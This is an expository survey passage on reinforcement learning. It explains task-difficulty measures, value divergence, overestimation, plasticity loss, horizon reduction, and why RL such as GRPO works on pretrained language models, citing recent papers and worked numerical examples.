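A correlation across such varied tasks does not show whether a measure can rank similar ones. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. One arm had a single 1-metre link, another had a single 1.65-metre link, and the third had two links totalling 1.65 metres. Dense rewards depended on the distance to the target at every step, while sparse rewards depended only on whether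 the arm was at the target.

They trained the algorithm SAC on all six tasks to check the true order of difficulty. The short single link was the easiest to learn and the two-link arm the hardest, and tasks were easier with dense rewards than with sparse ones. In the table, a higher value should mean an easier task.

| Rewards | Arm | PIC | POIC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
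| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.946 |

With dense rewards, PIC ranked the arms in reverse order of difficulty, with the two-link arm as the easiest. POIC correctly ranked that arm the hardest, but it rated the arm's sparse-reward task easier than its dense-reward one, even though SAC learned the dense version and failed on the sparse one.

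Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random weights rarely produce good policies for such tasks, and that neither measure accounts for how an agent explores during training. The way they estimated PIC may also have contributed. They sorted the returns into 100,000 bins but played only 500 episodes per network. Each network could therefore fill at most 500 bins, which limits its estimated entropy to ln 500, or 6.2, however unpredictable its returns are. The limit for all the networks together is ln 100,000, or 11.5, so PIC could reach 5.3 even if the weights had no effect. With sparse rewards there are only 51 possible returns, which largely removes this problem, and PIC then ranked the arms correctly.

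### What can be measured before training

Someone who has only a simulator can still measure how often random play earns a reward. If 10,000 random episodes earn none, the true success rate is very probably below 0.03%, and an algorithm that relies on random exploration is likely to struggle. They can also compare first moves by playing at random after each, and check how well a network predicts the returns of random episodes it has not trained on.

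These tests cover only the situations that random play reaches. The effective horizon also depends on action gaps later in the game, in states that an agent may reach only after it has learned to play the earlier steps well. Measuring those gaps requires solving much of the task. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) used simulation to estimate the effective horizon in randomly generated environments with at most 122 states, but left out those with random transitions because the estimate was too difficult to compute even at that size.

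Good results from untrained networks are more informative than bad ones. If 3% of random networks solve a task, training should be easy, but if none do, a better algorithm may still succeed. SAC could not learn the two-link arm task with sparse rewards, but it learned it when Nkhumise and colleagues added hindsight experience replay, which treats the position the arm reached as if it had been the target.

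## Why does training diverge or stall on tasks that can be solved?

Training can fail even when the agent has already collected the experience it needs. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used SAC to train an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, updating the agent's networks nine times for every step in the environment. The agent performed badly. They then gave its stored experience to an identical agent with fresh random weights, and the new agent quickly approached optimal performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the problem was how the first agent learned from them.

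The effective horizon does not cover failures of this kind, because it depends only on the environment and the starting policy.

### How bootstrapping can make values grow without limit

The simplest example has two states and a single weight, w. The network's estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the algorithm updates only the first state. Its target is γ times the value of the next state, or 2γw, and with step size α the update is

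w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1))·w.

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates. The first state's value and its target depend on the same weight, so raising the value towards the target also raises the target, and the gap between them never closes.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised this example in 1997, and van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use it to explain why three common ingredients can be dangerous together. Removing any one of them stops the growth:

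- **Function approximation.** In a table, the two values would be separate entries. The first would settle at 0.99 times the second and stay there.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the target were the actual return, which is zero, each update would shrink w by 10%.
- **Off-policy data.** This is data whose mix of situations differs from what the policy being learned would produce. Suppose the second state leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. An agent that updates every state it visits then makes ten updates there, on average, for each one at the first state. Each of the ten shrinks w by about 4% on average, so w goes to zero. One update at each state is not enough, since w would still grow by about 5% per pair.

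Murphy argues that the problem arises because bootstrapping methods generally do not minimise any fixed objective. They are still guaranteed to converge with linear functions and on-policy data. With off-policy data, guarantees usually require a modified algorithm or a special environment. For example, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that the unmodified algorithm can converge in chains where, in the long run, every transition occurs equally often in both directions.

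DQN combines all three ingredients, since it trains a neural network on bootstrapped targets with data from older policies. It is usually protected by a target network, a copy of the Q-network that supplies the targets and changes only at intervals. In the two-state example, the target network only slows the growth. If w settles between copies, it grows by a factor of 1.98 with each copy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes more generally that a target network makes training steadier but does not change where it ends up.

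Extra parameters can help prevent divergence. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second trainable weight u, which changed the two values to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the estimates first grew and then returned to zero. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) cites a proof that target networks can stabilise off-policy learning when a linear model has more parameters than it needs.

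### When deep agents diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often value estimates diverge by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings, with three runs each and about 20 million frames per run. No run produced infinite values, but many produced impossibly large ones. Rewards were clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but estimates often rose above a million before falling back below 100.

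The table shows how often plain Q-learning, without a target network, gave values above 100.

| What they varied | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real reward steps before bootstrapping (1 or 10) | 94% | 21% |
| Preference for replaying surprising steps (none or strongest) | 52% | 77% |
| Network size (small or larger) | 53% | 67% |

The first two results fit the theory, because adding up ten real rewards before using an estimate reduces bootstrapping, and replaying surprising steps more often makes the data more off-policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues did not expect the effect of network size, because they thought larger networks would behave more like tables. Larger networks still tended to score higher. Across all settings, runs with impossible values usually played worse, but some runs with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the best actions still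 had the highest estimates.

Those networks were small by current standards. In larger ones, values can diverge and never recover, as *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) showed with 612 runs on simulated robots. Most runs used SAC, which trains a policy alongside a critic, the network that estimates Q-values. The critics had layers of 2,048 units instead of the standard 256, and no normalisation. A program stopped any run whose critic error or Q-values exploded. With four updates per environment step, it stopped 31 of 64 runs on the walking robot Walker2d within 80,000 steps, and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant. The runs on each robot differed only in their random seeds.

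Runs whose Q-values grew faster early in training tended to fail sooner. Bu and colleagues measured this growth up to step 15,000, when the Q-values in runs that later failed were typically still less than a hundredth of the level at which they exploded. In pairs of runs, the one with faster early growth failed first 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% of the time on Ant. Stopping the runs with the fastest growth early cut computing time on Walker2d by about a tenth.

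Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed average and spread, can prevent this kind of divergence. On Walker2d, none of the 32 runs with normalisation diverged, compared with 17 of 32 runs with the same seeds and no normalisation. But the normalised runs had a lower median return.

Two papers offer theoretical accounts of why normalisation helps. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes a feedback loop like the one in the two-state example and attributes it to how unnormalised networks extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights can make off-policy learning converge without a target network or stored experience. The paper's algorithm, PQN, is competitive with Rainbow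 on Atari and can train up to 50 times faster than DQN. However, the proof does not guarantee good play, because learning may converge to the wrong values.

### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Q-learning also has an upward statistical bias, because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates as its target. Suppose every action in a state is worth 0, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of two is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. The highest of three averages 0.75, and with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick the average is almost exactly 1.

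Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states, which add errors of their own. In an endless task with three equally good actions in every state, no rewards, and fresh errors of this size at each update, the average overestimate b satisfies b = 0.99 × (b + 0.75) when γ = 0.99. It settles at about 74, even though every true value is 0.

The standard remedy is double Q-learning, which chooses the action with one set of estimates, q, and evaluates it with another, q′:

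target = r + γ q′(s′, the action with the highest q(s′, a)).

If the two sets have independent errors, the chosen action's value in the example is 0 on average. The DQN version uses the target network as q′. Because the target network is an older copy of q, their errors are correlated and some bias remains.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this correction without steadier targets by using the older network only to choose the action and taking the value from the current one. The share of runs with impossible values fell from 61% to 33%. It was about 10% with ordinary double Q-learning, which combines the correction with steadier targets.

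Algorithms for continuous control often use a more cautious version called clipped double Q-learning. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two target values (*Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization*, 2025). In the example, the lower of two estimates of a single action's value averages −0.5, so this method replaces some of the overestimation with underestimation. An agent is less likely to choose an action whose value it underestimates, so this error does not reinforce itself the way overestimation does.

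### Over-reliance on early data

An agent's first experiences come from a policy that is close to random, and training too much on them can ruin the rest of training. In an extreme test on the running robot, Nikishin and colleagues let SAC collect 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

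Practitioners don't deliberately train agents this way, but they do raise the replay ratio (the number of updates per environment step) to learn more from data that is hard to collect. The failed agent at the start of this section had a replay ratio of nine.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the stored experience. Performance drops after each reset, but in their examples it often recovered within a few thousand steps because the agent could relearn from everything it had collected. Deleting that experience as well seriously hurt performance. The table gives the interquartile mean score on each benchmark, with its 95% confidence interval. SPR learns Atari games from little data, and DrQ learns robot control from images.

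| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | 0.38 (0.36 to 0.39) | 0.48 (0.46 to 0.51) |
| SAC | Robots, state vectors | 501 (389 to 609) | 656 (549 to 753) |
| DrQ | Robots, images | 569 (475 to 662) | 762 (704 to 815) |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, though the intervals for SAC overlap. Resets made little difference on tasks such as cheetah-run, which the ordinary agent already learned reliably.

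Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting. Hussing and colleagues (2024) instead found that early divergence of the Q-values was responsible, as cited in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026). The first few steps cover only a small part of the possible actions, so the network's estimates for the others can diverge. A reset erases both overfitted weights and diverged Q-values, so the success of resets does not show which explanation is right. The results of Bu and colleagues support Hussing's explanation for large critics with high replay ratios.

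### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning new targets. This matters in reinforcement learning because the targets change whenever the policy or the value estimates do. To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp add random offsets to a network's own outputs, train it on these new targets for a fixed number of steps, and calculate

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before.

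If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

The clearest evidence comes from tasks that keep changing. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard methods gradually deteriorated on long series of image-recognition and reinforcement learning problems, until they learned no better than a shallow network. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar deterioration for DQN and Rainbow on Atari games. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports it for PPO on Slippery Ant, where the friction under a four-legged robot keeps changing.

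The remedies tested in the two 2023 papers only partly worked. In the Atari study, replacing the standard ReLU units with CReLUs, which pass on both the positive and negative parts of a signal, reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still could not make good use of what they had learned earlier. On Slippery Ant, continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising a few little-used units, helped PPO but did not fully preserve its plasticity.

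It is less clear how often loss of plasticity explains failure on a single, unchanging task. Researchers commonly look for dormant units, which output almost nothing for any input, and for low rank, meaning that many of a layer's outputs are nearly redundant. But these symptoms do not always stop learning. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, critics for HalfCheetah had more than three quarters of their units dormant, yet their Q-values stayed bounded and the agents kept improving. On Walker2d and Ant, the share of dormant units did not help predict which runs would diverge. Resets still improved the HalfCheetah agents, so dormancy may have slowed their learning.

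Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether preserving plasticity helps agents learn from noisy data. They trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks with random errors in the observations or actions. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their relative advantage grew with observation noise. On the easiest task, resets did not improve the final score, and noise sometimes preserved plasticity. Combining resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, but better under action noise. With five seeds per method, small differences like these could be due to chance. In the hardest settings, runaway Q-values were the main cause of failure, and gradual loss of plasticity mattered less.

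The 2026 work therefore gives good reason to monitor Q-values separately from dormant units, but it has not settled what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes from theory, loss of rank and weakening gradients, and proposes sample weight decay to counter the second. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, hold that researchers have not yet clearly identified the causal mechanisms. They find that how much plasticity PPO loses depends strongly on how randomly its policy chooses actions, which would make exploration and plasticity harder to tune separately.

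### Errors that build up over a long horizon

More data does not necessarily solve these problems. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting during training. They generated up to one billion steps of simulated robot experience per task, about 1,000 times as much as usual. The hardest of the four tasks required a robot arm to move eight cubes to given positions. Two others required the arm to solve button puzzles, and the fourth required a humanoid robot to walk through a giant maze.

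They made the tasks easier to learn in other respects by giving the agents exact positions instead of images and leaving out goals that might require skills absent from the data. They then trained four standard methods. Flow BC imitates the behaviour in the dataset. IQL and SAC+BC learn Q-values by one-step bootstrapping, while CRL learns without bootstrapping to predict which goals an action leads towards.

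All four methods scored 0% on the cube task, even with a billion steps of data. On the puzzles, none exceeded 19%, and nearly all of their successes came from one of the five test goals. Park and colleagues also trained SAC+BC with networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days. The larger networks helped somewhat on some tasks but did not solve the cube task. Changing the learning rate, batch size, architecture or length of training also made little difference across the four tasks. With only two cubes or a smaller puzzle, the standard methods generally improved as the data increased, so the way the data was collected probably did not cause the failures.

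Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the tasks was the cause. With one-step bootstrapping, each state's target includes the estimated value of the next state, so errors can add up. If each target is too high by b and there is no discounting, the estimate d steps from the end is too high by about d × b. With n-step targets, which add up n real rewards before using an estimate, the error is added only about d/n times. For d = 4,096 and b = 0.01, the total error is about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets.

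To test this, they built a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. Unlike the combination lock discussed earlier, this task requires no exploration, because the dataset covers every part of the chain.

Park and colleagues trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on chains of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's success rate fell faster as the chains grew longer. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end, as one would expect if errors accumulate. Training error can therefore be low even when the learned values are badly wrong. Larger networks and slower updates helped the one-step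 version little or not at all.

Long chains require precise value estimates. At the start of the 4,096-state chain, the correct action is worth about −4,095 and the wrong one about −4,096, because a mistake there adds only one step. An error shared by both actions would cancel out, but errors that vary between actions can easily hide a difference of 1.

### How SHARSA shortens the horizon

Accumulated value errors cannot be the whole explanation, because flow BC and CRL do not bootstrap and they failed on the cube task too. Park and colleagues argue that the policy has its own difficulty with long tasks, since the best next action can depend in a complicated way on a distant goal. Their method, SHARSA, therefore shortens both the chain of value estimates and the distance that the policy has to plan. At each step, it works as follows:

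1. A high-level policy, trained by imitation, proposes 32 subgoals. Each is a situation that the agent might reach in n steps, where n is 25 or 50 depending on the task.
2. A value network scores the subgoals, and the agent keeps the best one.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, chooses an action that leads towards that subgoal.

The value network learns from n-step targets based on the behaviour in the dataset. The targets don't take a maximum over actions, so training avoids the overestimation described above. A variant called double SHARSA also samples 32 low-level actions and uses a second value network to choose between them.

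The table shows success rates with a billion steps of data. Park and colleagues used four seeds and tuned the main settings separately for each task.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IQL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| CRL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Flow BC with subgoals | 27% | 5% | 4% |
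| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% |

The two versions of SAC+BC use the same networks and, apart from the n-step targets, the same training objective, so their results are good evidence that shorter value chains help on the puzzles. On the cube task, only methods with subgoals had any success.

SHARSA does not solve the cube task, however. Its score fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion, and nearly all its successes came from one of the five goals. Imitation with subgoals did slightly better, so SHARSA's value network may not have helped on this task. SHARSA was not the best method in the maze either. After the first million updates on the largest dataset, SAC+BC with n-step targets had a success rate of 82%, CRL 62%, double SHARSA 59% and SHARSA 48%.

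### When a shorter horizon hides the best policy

Shortening the horizon can also remove information that an agent needs. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with three small environments. In one, a greedy action earns 1 at each of 11 steps, but using it once triggers a penalty of 100 at the end. An agent that counts only the first 11 rewards chooses the greedy action every time, because its return appears to be 11 when it is actually −89. An agent that never took the greedy action would get 0.

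In the other two environments, the first action determines whether the agent eventually earns a reward, but the training segments leave out both that action and the information that would reveal its effect. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so no algorithm trained only on them can reliably choose the better action, however much data it has.

Nidadala and Guthi criticise n-step targets, among other methods, but their proofs do not cover SHARSA's use of them. The proofs concern learners that ignore everything after a segment or never see what came before it. An n-step target adds an estimate of what follows the segment, so it can carry a later penalty back to earlier states. This works only if the state shows whether the agent has been greedy, because otherwise the estimate is the same for a greedy agent and a patient one.

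SHARSA also assumes, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, that the behaviour in the dataset is close to optimal over short segments. If a robot in the data often wandered before reaching a subgoal, the n-step rewards would include the wasted moves. With longer segments, less error accumulates, but the assumption is less likely to hold.

### Sudden drops in return after small updates

A small change to its weights can make even a successful policy fail. In Park and colleagues' chain, an agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value succeeds every time once it has learned every correct action. But at the first state, the two Q-values differ by only about one part in 4,000, so an update that barely changes them can reverse their order. The agent then takes the wrong action there every time and never leaves that state, and its success rate falls from 100% to zero.

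A policy that chooses actions by probability changes more smoothly, but small changes can still add up over a long episode. Suppose a task has 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step succeeds 13% of the time. Raising that chance to 2% lowers its success rate to less than 2%.

PPO's failure on HalfCheetah without its limit on policy updates suggests that the limit reduces this danger. Small updates can still do harm, because the limit applies to action probabilities and not to the return. Raising the chance of a mistake from 1% to 1.2% per step stays within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability, but it lowers the success rate in the 200-step task from 13% to 9%. Ten such updates in a row would raise the chance of a mistake to about 6% per step and cut the success rate to about three in a million.

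## Why does reinforcement learning work on pretrained language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. Developers often train these models with a verifiable reward, which a program computes once the answer is complete, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. This training has become a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming, even though the task looks like a combination lock with far more actions and a far longer horizon.

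Reinforcement learning works on pretrained language models because training starts from a model that has already learned from human text to write grammatical sentences and mostly valid algebra. Random exploration therefore finds the reward far sooner than it would starting from the random policy, just as a good pretrained policy can shorten the effective horizon of a game.

### Learning from groups of answers

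A common algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, a variant of PPO. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used it with 512 problems per training step and 16 sampled answers to each. A program marks every answer 1 or 0, and each answer receives the advantage

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other answers. It limits the size of each update, as PPO does. It uses no Q-function or bootstrapping, so value estimates cannot diverge as they can in DQN or SAC.

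If one answer out of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the others each get −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group.

If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This probability is 81% for p = 0.1 and 1.6% for p = 0.001. In the second case, the model writes an average of 1,000 answers for each correct one.

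### Weak starting models

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AUXSPEC* when they trained models to write program specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A specification states formally what a program must do. Before this training, a 9-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable specification in 0.2% of attempts, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so in 4.5%. If the success rate were 0.2% on every task, only 3% of groups would contain a success.

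Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on 19,492 worked examples raised the two models' success rates to 10.1% and 18.7%. Even so, 47% of the smaller model's specification groups and 37% of the larger model's contained no success during reinforcement learning. An average success rate can hide many problems that the model almost never solves.

Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. An answer earns 0.1 if it does not compile, 0.2 if it compiles but fails when the tests run, 0.4 if it fails only a final quality check by other language models, and 1 if it passes everything. Rewards then differed within 86% to 88% of the groups that had no success. The intermediate values must be chosen carefully, because a model can learn to collect partial credit. Specifications that merely restate a solution algorithm earned 0.1, whereas a reward of 0.3 would have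 given them a positive advantage in groups without a full success.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning could improve even a very weak model. In one test, none of a 4-billion-parameter model's 1,200 attempts compiled at first. Fine-tuning raised its success rate to 1.2%, and 120 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 24%.

### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much depends on the starting model. They measure its quality with a coverage coefficient,

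C = the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of π*(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt),

where π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best policy when there is a penalty for moving away from it. If the starting model writes a certain proof once in a million attempts and the best policy writes it half the time, C is at least 500,000. Roughly speaking, C is the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance.

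Their analysis counts the answers that a checker has to mark separately from those that the model has to generate. Methods that explore only by chance can need about C marked answers. An algorithm with an exploration bonus can need a number that depends on the complexity of the policy and the precision required, but not on C. Good coverage is therefore unnecessary if only the number of marked answers has to be kept small.

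For generating answers, however, Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns about possible answers by sampling them must draw at least about C samples, unless it has a sizeable fraction of all possible answers marked. C is small if the penalty for leaving the starting model is strong, because the best policy cannot move far. The proof uses a case with a single good answer that the starting model rarely produces. The algorithm must either sample from the starting model until that answer appears or search for policy settings that make it likely, and the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

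Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit while keeping the number of marked answers low. It works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting model and sends a pair to the checker only if the pair differs in some new way from those already marked. The number of marked pairs stays limited however many it draws.
2. It fits an estimate of the reward to the marked answers, uses the estimate to select among further samples, has the selected answers marked, and repeats.

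This would help if each check required an expert or a long computation. Rare answers would still take a lot of computation, since the finished policy may need about C draws from the starting model to produce one answer.

Exploring token by token can be more efficient. Suppose the best policy is twice as likely as the starting model to make the right choice at each of 20 points. The ratio of their probabilities is 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole answer, but only 2 at each point. Under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace C with a coefficient for single tokens. Their method has to return to partial answers and continue them differently, which is easy with text because one can feed the same beginning back into the model.

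These theorems cover policies with fixed features and one adjustable set of weights, like a language model in which only the last layer can change. Ordinary training changes the features too, so the lower bound does not strictly apply to it.

### When a final reward can teach the right steps

Even if correct answers turn up often, the reward does not reveal which steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified model that already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

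ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses the skill there) / P(correct answer | it uses another one).

On average, training makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the right sequence if, at every step, ρ is at least 1 + α for the right skill and below 1 for all others, and this stays true as the model improves. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. The condition on ρ holds if every mistake lowers the chance of a correct answer. For example, if the model recovers from each mistake half the time, α is at least 1 however long the answer is.

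Parity problems have no such structure. The model sees a row of bits and has to learn, from right-or-wrong feedback alone, which bits to include when working out whether the total is odd or even. Any wrong selection still gives the correct answer half the time. A correct choice about one bit therefore helps only if all the other choices are right too, so α is 1/2^(d−1) for d bits. With 20 bits that is one in 524,288, the same signal as in the 20-step combination lock.

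Training can also settle on the wrong steps because the starting model is poor. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct. Writing 2, 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers are always wrong. If the model starts by writing 1 with probability 0.3 at each step, it succeeds 30% of the time after a first 1 and 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5) after a first 2, so training makes a first 2 more likely. If the starting probability is 0.4, the figures are 40% and 30%, and training makes a first 1 more likely. Training with large batches converges to a success rate of 50% when the starting probability is below one third, and to 100% when it is above.

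At a starting probability of 0.3, about a third of all answers are correct and 9% are the ideal 1, 1, so this failure does not come from a lack of successes. But the example depends on the model choosing its skill by position, without taking the prompt into account. A model that could use the prompt would escape this trap, because when the prompt is 2, only 1, 1 ever earns a reward. Real language models do respond to the prompt, so the example shows only that such traps are possible. How often they occur in practice is unknown.

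### Does training add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already samples, it might never teach the model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when k was large. The starting models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used.

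For example, suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5%, and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training makes it solve A every time and B never, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The model can easily lose its ability to solve B, because 85% of groups of 16 attempts at B would contain no correct answer.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before this training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts each, and it averaged a 23.5% success rate on a single attempt. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers, while longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

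Others replied that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues think this depends on the task. After they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its pass@1024 typically fell on mathematical tests, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a task that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also expand what a model can solve.

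Cheng and colleagues also compared the two models' solution strategies on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the starting model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. The starting model may still use these strategies occasionally, because a strategy it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

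### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, split the gains of 20 publicly released models into three parts. All of them started from models that already reasoned at length before answering. Finishing means completing the answer within the token limit, reliability means being right more often once finished, and reach means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong. (Yang subtracts the reverse cases from reach.)

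Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. If reach is zero, Yang's method attributes 16.5 points of the 19.5-point gain to finishing (0.30 × 0.55) and 3 to reliability (0.60 × 0.05).

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Giving the starting models more tokens often had the same effect as training them. On problems where training helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. For the 16 models whose starting versions nearly always finished within the limit used in training, most of the gain on physics came from improved reliability.

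Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model solved most of them when given more attempts, and only five held up as real differences in physics. Two of the five came from ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps, but across all the models, longer training did not predict greater reach.

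If the starting model never solved a problem in eight attempts but ran out of tokens on at least one of them, Yang counts the improvement as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, though no other model's would exceed 2.

Wang and colleagues' results on program specifications are the strongest evidence on the other side. They compared the 27-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 300 problems. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts per problem up to 256. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model did with 256.

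Part of this gain may be recovery from damage that fine-tuning did to the model's other abilities. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 84% to 31% after fine-tuning and returned to 69% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained model's lead in pass@k narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between k = 128 and k = 256, so the starting model might have closed more of the gap with more attempts.

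No finite number of attempts, k, can show whether an ability is new in an absolute sense, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. A problem the model solves once in 100,000 attempts will look unsolved in more than 99% of tests with 256 attempts. The evidence fits the more limited claim that training mostly improves reliability where the starting model is already strong, and that it can greatly extend what a model solves in a practical number of attempts where successes are rare but the reward still distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

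### Failures that persist through training

Some mistakes persist even when the model can solve the problem. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched trained models' answers for phrases that predict failure. For a one-billion-parameter model working on school mathematics, these phrases included "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". Late in training, answers with such a phrase were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. The phrases mark points from which the model rarely recovers, but they do not cause the failures.

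Over 210 training steps, the model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of answers with these phrases stayed between 5% and 7%. For 46% of the affected questions, at least one of the other four answers in the group was correct, so the model could solve those questions but had not learned how to continue once it started rechecking. GRPO does little to teach this, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage and few answers succeed after rechecking begins.

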